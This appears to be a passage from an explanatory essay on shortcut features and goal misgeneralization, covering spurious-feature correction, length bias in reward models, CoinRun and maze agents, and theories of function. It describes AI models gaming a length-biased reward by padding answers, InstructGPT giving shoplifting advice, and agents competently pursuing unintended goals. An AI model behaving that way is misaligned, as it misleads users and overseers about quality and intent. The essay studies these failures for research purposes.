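If a feature is useful but unreliable, developers could keep it and correct how the network uses it. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows when they can do this at a new site without labels from that site. The correction requires a stable feature, which predicts the label equally well at every site, and an unstable feature that is independent of the stable one given the label.

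In the two-cue X-ray network, the lesion is stable and the token is not. At a new hospital, a program first makes a provisional diagnosis from the lesion alone. It calls a patient with a shadow ill with a probability of 80% and a patient without one ill with a probability of 20%. These diagnoses are right for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of ill patients and the same share of healthy ones. The program then finds the share *q* of patients with the token on the "ill" side whose provisional diagnosis is "ill". The errors in the provisional diagnoses have nothing to do with the token, so it can correct for them:

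P(ill | token on the "ill" side) = (*q* + 0.68 − 1)/(0.68 + 0.68 − 1)

Suppose technicians at a third hospital usually put the token on the opposite side, so that it matches the label in only 10% of X-rays.

| Hospital | *q* | Corrected probability | Loss, original network | Loss, lesion only | Loss, corrected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 66.2% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| New | 50.0% | 50% | 1.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
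| Third | 35.6% | 10% | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The corrected network uses the token at the training hospital, gives it no weight at the new one and reverses its weight at the third. It never performs worse than the network without the token. This is a strong argument against routinely removing unstable features, and it suggests that the problem was the fixed weight on the token.

The experiments support the calculation. On one artificial dataset, a network trained in the ordinary way had a test accuracy of 9.9%, compared with 74.9% for one trained for invariance and 89.2% for the corrected one. The gains were smaller on real images. The corrected network classified sketches of objects with 71.8% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training, and all the methods did about equally well on medical images of tissue. Eastwood and colleagues say that the hardest part in practice may be getting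 a stable feature whose probabilities are accurate. The 2026 proposal to recalibrate X-ray networks for patients with chest drains likewise keeps the feature and changes what the network infers from it.

A developer still has to choose the stable feature. If they wrongly chose the token, the provisional diagnoses at the new hospital would be random. The shadow would not correlate with those diagnoses, so the program would discard it, even though it is the only cue that works.

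### A gender detector with a second use

One of the units that Marks and colleagues switched off also makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. This does not help distinguish professors from nurses, but a language model needs something like it to continue a biography, and needs to track gender to choose between "he" and "she". Switching the unit off did no harm in their experiment because they used the edited network only as a classifier. If a company used one network both to sort biographies and to write them, switching the unit off for both tasks would damage the writing.

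Genes can have several effects too. HIV usually uses a protein called CCR5 to enter cells, and people who inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene strongly resist most strains of the virus. But immune cells also use the protein, and these people are more likely to fall ill if they catch West Nile virus. Whether someone is better off without a working copy of the gene depends partly on which virus they are likely to be exposed to.

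On the selected-effect account, the detector's function depends on how it arose. The language model learned to predict words before anyone trained it to classify professions, and the later training did not alter the model. The detector's function is therefore to help predict words. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a useful trait that selection did not shape for its current use. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped any fly. Gould and Vrba would call the new benefit an "effect" and reserve "function" for what selection shaped the trait to do.

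By this standard, using the gender detector to classify professions is an exaptation, but so is using the nursing detector, because both arose by helping to predict words. The standard therefore doesn't identify which one is the shortcut. The top layer's weights have a separate history, however, because training set them for sorting biographies. This suggests that developers can remove the classifier's reliance on gender in that layer and leave the gender detector alone.

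A causal-role analysis leads to much the same advice for a different reason. The detector contributes to writing and interferes with classifying professions, so we have to state its role separately for each capacity. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, because the best division depends on what researchers want to explain or control. A unit labelled "female" may be fine for describing the classifier but too coarse for editing the writer, where surnames and pronouns have to be treated separately.

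If the two uses can't be separated by their connections, they may be separable by how strongly the unit activates. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares muting a unit completely with suppressing only the activity characteristic of the unwanted concept. Partial suppression removed concepts effectively and, on all but one dataset, damaged the model's ability to predict text the least.

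On the deployment account, the detector is legitimate in the writer but not in the classifier, even if both run on the same weights. If the company can't remove it from the classifier without damaging the writer, it has to decide which product matters more or pay for two networks.

### Answer length in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers and was trained on pairs in which people chose the better answer. Longer answers tend to score higher. Length is partly a sign of quality, because a longer answer often explains more, but adding words is also an easy way to raise a score.

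Reward models usually convert the difference between two scores into a probability, P(people prefer A) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Suppose that when one answer is twice as long as the other, people choose the longer one twice as often as the shorter. A reward model that used only length would learn to add ln 2, or about 0.69, to an answer's score for each doubling of its length. This is a reasonable rule for choosing between answers like those in its training data, and it is right two times out of three.

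Suppose a developer trains a language model to maximise this reward. The model can add 2.08 to its score by repeating itself until its answer is eight times as long. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the padded answer by 8 to 1, though it contains nothing new. The correlation between length and preference, like the one behind the asthma rule, stopped holding once someone acted on it.

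Real reward models rely heavily on length, though they also use other features. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward during such training came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement in later evaluations. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues studied an automatic evaluation in which one language model judges another's answers against a fixed set. The judged model's win rate ranged from 23% to 64% depending on whether they asked it to be concise or verbose. When they adjusted the comparison to estimate what the judge would have preferred at equal length, the range narrowed to between 42% and 52%.

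Lichang Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one output of a reward model to follow length and another to be independent of it, then discarded the first before training the language model. In 2026 *UNMASK* applied its search to a collection of preference data for reward models and found readable patterns that correlated with people's choices. It did not test whether any reward model used these patterns, so they are only candidates for removal.

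| Account | Length as a cue for ranking existing answers | Length as a reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| Selected-effect | The response works as it did when training kept it | Outside Normal conditions, because length no longer goes with content |
| Causal-role | Contributes to predicting people's choices | Contributes to a high reward and interferes with writing better answers |
| Deployment | Legitimate if the ranking is meant to predict what people choose | Illegitimate if the aim is better answers and padding counts as worse |

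The accounts largely agree that a reward model good enough for ranking may need changing before anyone trains against it, but they give less guidance on how much of its response to length to remove. If a student asks for a full proof, a short answer may be worse *because* it is short, and a score independent of length could miss that. If a driver asks which exit to take, almost any extra sentence is a nuisance. A company making a tutor and one making a navigation assistant could therefore start from the same preference data and each be right to remove a different amount.

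## Goal misgeneralization: two goals that earned the same reward

In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong thing from rewards that were right every time. By contrast, a language model that pads its answers because longer answers earned more reward has learned what it was rewarded for. Researchers study goal misgeneralization mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numbers as rewards, and training changes its weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the best-known case, an agent earned a reward for touching a coin that always lay at the end of a video-game level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent usually still ran to the end.

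This shortcut is much like the X-ray network's, but unlike the X-ray data, the game's code determines what earns a reward in every possible level, including levels the agent never played. This training process should therefore contain its own standard for telling the right feature from the wrong one, if any training process does.

### Wrong rewards, incompetence and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) says that an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R in new conditions because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′, while still acting capably. R is called the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

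Langosco and colleagues make "acts capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal, and in the second, it follows a simple fixed rule that links what it observes to a move. They average over the possible goals and the possible rules, and count the agent as goal-directed if its path is more probable given a goal than given a rule. In a small grid world, a path that led straight to where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for the path of an agent that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They note that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

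*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in new conditions, a system is capable of the intended task but its behavior fits some other task instead. "Capable" means that developers could quickly tune the system to do the intended task well. The system need not represent a goal internally.

The main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a second bot often visited them in that order, and the agent could follow it. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, even though its input included its score. When they instead turned the image the agent received upside down, it got stuck.

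| Failure | Reward in the new conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | High, but developers dislike the result | A language model pads its answers |
| Incompetence | Low, because the agent does nothing coherent | The agent gets stuck when its picture is upside down |
| Goal misgeneralization | Low, because the agent competently does something else | The agent follows the bot to the wrong spheres |

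*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a misspecified reward and a misgeneralized goal can occur together. It can be hard to tell which has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If training included few such questions, the model may have learned to be informative in all circumstances, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the reward was misspecified. The model's answer is the same in both cases, so only the training records could show which occurred.

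### What happened in CoinRun

The coin comes from CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the far left and has to get past monsters, saws and lava. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, says the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". An agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks the end of the level would both reach the coin.

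Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was always beside the right-hand wall, and touching it was the only way to earn a reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, and generally ignored the coin.

Running right picks up many coins by accident, so the agent's success rate has to be compared with that of a program that ignores the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 new levels. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got it in 55.5%, and the difference could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. Shah and colleagues made the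 coin invisible to their own CoinRun agent, and its score stayed almost exactly the same. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed slightly fewer coins than it would have if it couldn't see them, so the coin may have had a small effect on its behavior.

Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure rate, and that moving it in more levels helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

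It is surprising that moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough. Going by Armstrong and colleagues' figure, an agent that ignores moved coins still gets 59% of them, so it loses at most 0.02 × 41%, or about 0.8%, of the total reward. As with the one misleading token among 1,000 X-rays, a rare exception can separate two goals if training continues long enough for the exception to have an effect.

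### The coin, the wall and the way right

Touching the coin caused the reward, and reaching the wall did not. We can check this as Sober would, by moving the coin away from the wall and seeing which one earns the reward. So the agent's habit of running right persisted because it led to coins, and a selected-effect theorist can say that the habit's function is to reach coins.

It is less clear what the agent's detectors represent. The agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, which training uses to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached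 the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, the actor tended to go right, and neither depended much on the coin.

On Millikan's rule, a high estimate from the critic means that a coin is within reach, because using the estimate improved the agent's rewards only when that was true. A high estimate at a wall without a coin is therefore wrong. On Neander's rule, the estimate is about the wall, because the wall triggers it. Her clause about causal chains doesn't extend the meaning to the coin, because the program that generated the levels placed both objects and neither caused the other.

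Millikan's rule supports the agent's critics on the basis of the game's code rather than their opinion. Some vertical indeterminacy remains because, strictly speaking, the reward came from a line of code that checked whether the agent was touching the coin. This doesn't matter when the coin moves, but it would if an agent found a way to trigger the code without a coin.

The two rules also differ about how much two agents can have in common. *Understanding RL Vision* studies another CoinRun agent, which played the original version of the game for about two billion steps. Its critic did have a coin detector. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall set the detector off, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. On Neander's rule, this critic has a signal about coins that Langosco and colleagues' critic seems to lack. Millikan's rule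 can give signals in both critics the same meaning, because coins were the source of reward in both. (A coin detector doesn't show that the agent would turn back for a coin it had passed, which depends on the actor.)

### Malfunction or an unfamiliar level

In CoinRun, the Normal conditions for running right include a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent still runs right, as training selected it to do, but this no longer earns the reward. Even on Millikan's rule, the critic makes a mistake without malfunctioning.

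But the agent that got stuck when its picture was upside down was also outside its Normal conditions, because training had selected its vision for upright pictures. The selected-effect account therefore doesn't distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, although the researchers who defined goal misgeneralization consider that difference important. A competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that is stuck.

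*Understanding RL Vision* gives an example of real malfunction. The researchers edited their agent's weights to blind it to saws. It then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a saw, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. These were ordinary levels with the coin in the usual place, so the fault was in the agent, not its surroundings.

On the deployment account, the unedited agent fails at its function if people use it to collect coins and someone moves the coin. But if a game studio uses it to check that players can reach the end of each new level, running past the coin is correct, and an agent that stopped at the coin would be defective.

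### Cheese and corner in one network

Asking which goal an agent learned assumes that it learned one. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region of squares in the top right corner of the maze. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them.

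Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the square where the routes divided, predicted the mouse's choice of route with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse tended to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by, even after controlling for the number of steps needed to reach it.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Of the 128 channels (grids of activity) halfway through the network, 11 appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere.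 Moving the real cheese steered the mouse more effectively, so there must be other cheese-tracking parts that they didn't find.

On the causal-role account, the function of these channels is to supply a destination, which contributes to the mouse's capacity to reach cheese. Other parts of the network contribute to the mouse's capacity to reach the corner. Selection could explain both, because heading for the corner brought the mouse most of the way to the cheese in training, but it still had to find the cheese among the last few squares. Saying that the mouse "learned the corner instead of the cheese" therefore summarizes its worst mistakes fairly but describes the network poorly.

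### Butlin on systems with goals

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals and that supervised learning, the kind used to train image classifiers, does not. During training, a classifier gets the correct answer right after each picture, and its own answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an agent's move affects the situation it faces next, and the reward for a good move may come much later.

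One method, Q-learning, shows how training can take account of this. The program keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + *γ*Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose touching the coin earns 10, *γ* is 0.9, and the agent has to jump first. The estimate for touching the coin rises towards 10, and the estimate for jumping then rises towards 9, although jumping earns nothing itself. (The CoinRun agents used a different method, in which the critic does a similar job.)

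The agent learns to jump because jumping leads to reward. On Butlin's account, an entity is an agent if learning has shaped its outputs through their contribution to reward over a whole episode. The standard of success then applies to the whole system, not just its parts, which is what Butlin means by having a goal. An agent keeps its goals after developers freeze its weights, because its history still explains what it does.

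Butlin's account doesn't fully settle which goal the CoinRun agent has. He explains an agent's outputs by their contribution to "greater reward", and in CoinRun only coins bring reward, so running past a coin is a failure by the agent's own standard. But reaching the end also contributed to reward in every training level, because the coin was there. To exclude it, we have to ask what would have earned a reward in levels the agent never played, and Butlin's account doesn't mention those. The account also isn't meant to predict behaviour. Butlin distinguishes this sense of "goal" from the one in which animals behave in a goal-directed way rather than out of habit, so he could agree with Langosco and colleagues that the agent behaves as if it sought the end of the level.

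Shah and colleagues use "goal" more loosely than Butlin does. They suggest that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks had the misgeneralized goal of detecting the hospital, whereas on Butlin's account those networks have functions but no goals.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples of asking for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known. It behaved as if the goal was to ask at least one question before answering.

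None of Gopher's weights changed, so selection didn't keep this behaviour for its effects. Butlin also denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent. But the problem is the same as in CoinRun, because the ten examples fit both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask, then answer". This ambiguity arose without selection, so a better theory of selection wouldn't remove it.

Stating the goal in words helps but is not always enough. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model always solved mazes in which it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the model's route, even though the prompt stated the intended goal. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

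### Training on the levels where the goals differ

If two goals earn the same reward in the training environment, training may produce the wrong one, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in general terms. Developers can remove the ambiguity by adding levels where the goals lead to different behaviour, but they may not know which levels those are.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require this knowledge. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. A second program looks for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

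Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner, where the cheese is in 99% of mazes, and gets nothing in the rest. Its average reward is 99% of the maximum, so ordinary training may stop there. But its regret is as high as possible in the other 1% of mazes and zero everywhere else, so the second program, which looks for high regret, will keep choosing mazes from that 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole level (here, the maze) and its worst-case regret is within *ε* of the lowest achievable, its reward is within *ε* of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

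In the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal in two of the three games until about 10% of training levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, about 1% was enough. In the game with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most flexible of these methods, when given the exact regret, did well in all three games even when distinguishing levels were extremely rare.

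Programs usually have to estimate regret, however, and the estimate can be wrong. In one of the games, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests but may learn to hoard keys. The estimate used the highest reward so far in a level as the best possible reward. Where chests were scarce, the mouse rarely scored well, so its estimated regret was small. The flexible method then did worse than ordinary training.

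Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the method also needs the right reward in the unusual levels. A game's code supplies it automatically, but for the X-ray network, someone would have to collect and label pictures from hospitals that put their tokens elsewhere. The second program can't find such hospitals unless the developers have included them among the possibilities, so the method still depends on the developers' choice of environments.

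Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve this problem without new rewards. Their program used pictures from 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person could then convey the developers' intention with a single choice between two pictures that represented the candidates. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. The algorithm that finds the candidates is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how far the method extends.

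### Predicting a goal from the training history

If neither goal earns more reward, something else must determine which one the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen.

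They gave each object a score and converted the difference between two scores into a probability that the agent would prefer one object to the other, as reward models do with answers. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

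Those preferences depended on the agents' whole training history. Agents kept some preference for features of their first object even if the second object didn't share them. When the two objects had a feature in common, the agents' preference for it was stronger, and their preference for the second object's other features was much weaker. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could produce different preferences.

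Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent prefers therefore depends on the particular objects and perhaps on the network, and can't be predicted from the fact that both features always came with the reward. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts preferences from the order of training and a few numbers for how noticeable and how similar the features are. It was accurate even for kinds of training history that it hadn't been fitted to. This supports Saphra's advice to study how a network developed, but the history of rewards alone would not have been enough to predict the preferences.

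### The comparison with human evolution

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most of us care more about food or love than about having as many children as possible. The usual examples are sugar and contraception. A liking for sweet things led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now leads many people to eat more sugar than is good for them. Sexual desire led to children until people found ways to have sex without conceiving. People are still highly competent, but they use that competence to pursue things that used to go along with reproduction.

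One objection is that evolution had no intended objective, so there was no goal for us to get wrong. Selected-effect theorists would add that functions belong to particular parts and dispositions. The function of a sweet tooth is to lead us to food that gives energy, but a person as a whole doesn't have the function of maximizing descendants. This objection implies that we made no error, but it doesn't refute the prediction that selecting for one effect can produce creatures that pursue another.

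Another objection is that evolution shapes behaviour only indirectly. It selects genes, which build a brain, and the brain then learns from its own rewards, such as sweetness and company. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that determine the agent's actions. A closer comparison to an agent's training would be a person's learning within a lifetime, and people do tend to pursue what has rewarded them before.

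The diagnosis depends on whether we compare a network's training to natural selection or to an individual's learning. If natural selection is the training process, someone who drinks artificially sweetened lemonade has a misgeneralized goal, because they seek sweetness where it no longer brings energy. If the person's own learning is the training process, they are getting exactly the reward they learned to seek, and the reward is misspecified. Buckner replies to critics who say that networks only exploit their rewards by calling humans "notorious reward-hackers", which fits the second diagnosis.

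Developers can also put moved coins in the training levels if they think of it, whereas evolution could not add contraceptives to the ancestral environment. The comparison with evolution is therefore weak evidence about how often goal misgeneralization will occur. CoinRun is better evidence that it can occur, because it involves an actual trained network.

### What a verdict about function would change

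A developer who accepts Millikan's rule and concludes that the agent's signals are about coins will predict its next move wrongly. Neander's rule gives a better prediction, but only after experiments with missing coins and open walls have shown what the agent responds to. Those experiments already give the developer the prediction, so the rule adds only a description.

Whether an agent is malfunctioning affects how to repair it. Reloading the original weights would fix the agent that can't see saws, but not the agent that runs past coins, because its original weights cause that behavior. That agent needs training on new levels, and if the reward itself is wrong, more levels with the same reward won't help.

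It also matters whether a failure comes from incompetence or from the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Better predictions will help if the agent fails because it predicts the world badly, but if its model of reward is biased, they may only make it more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal. Testing what the agent can do and what it pursues will distinguish these two kinds of failure, which theories of function don't do.

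The concept of normal conditions is useful even when nobody knows which goal an agent has learned. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies CoinRun agents that can ask a mentor for help, and measures how often they reach the coin for a given number of requests. To decide when to ask, an agent needs some sign that a level is unlike those it trained on, such as a coin in the middle of the level. It doesn't need a theory of what its detectors mean, but the mentor still has to know that the goal is to reach the coin.
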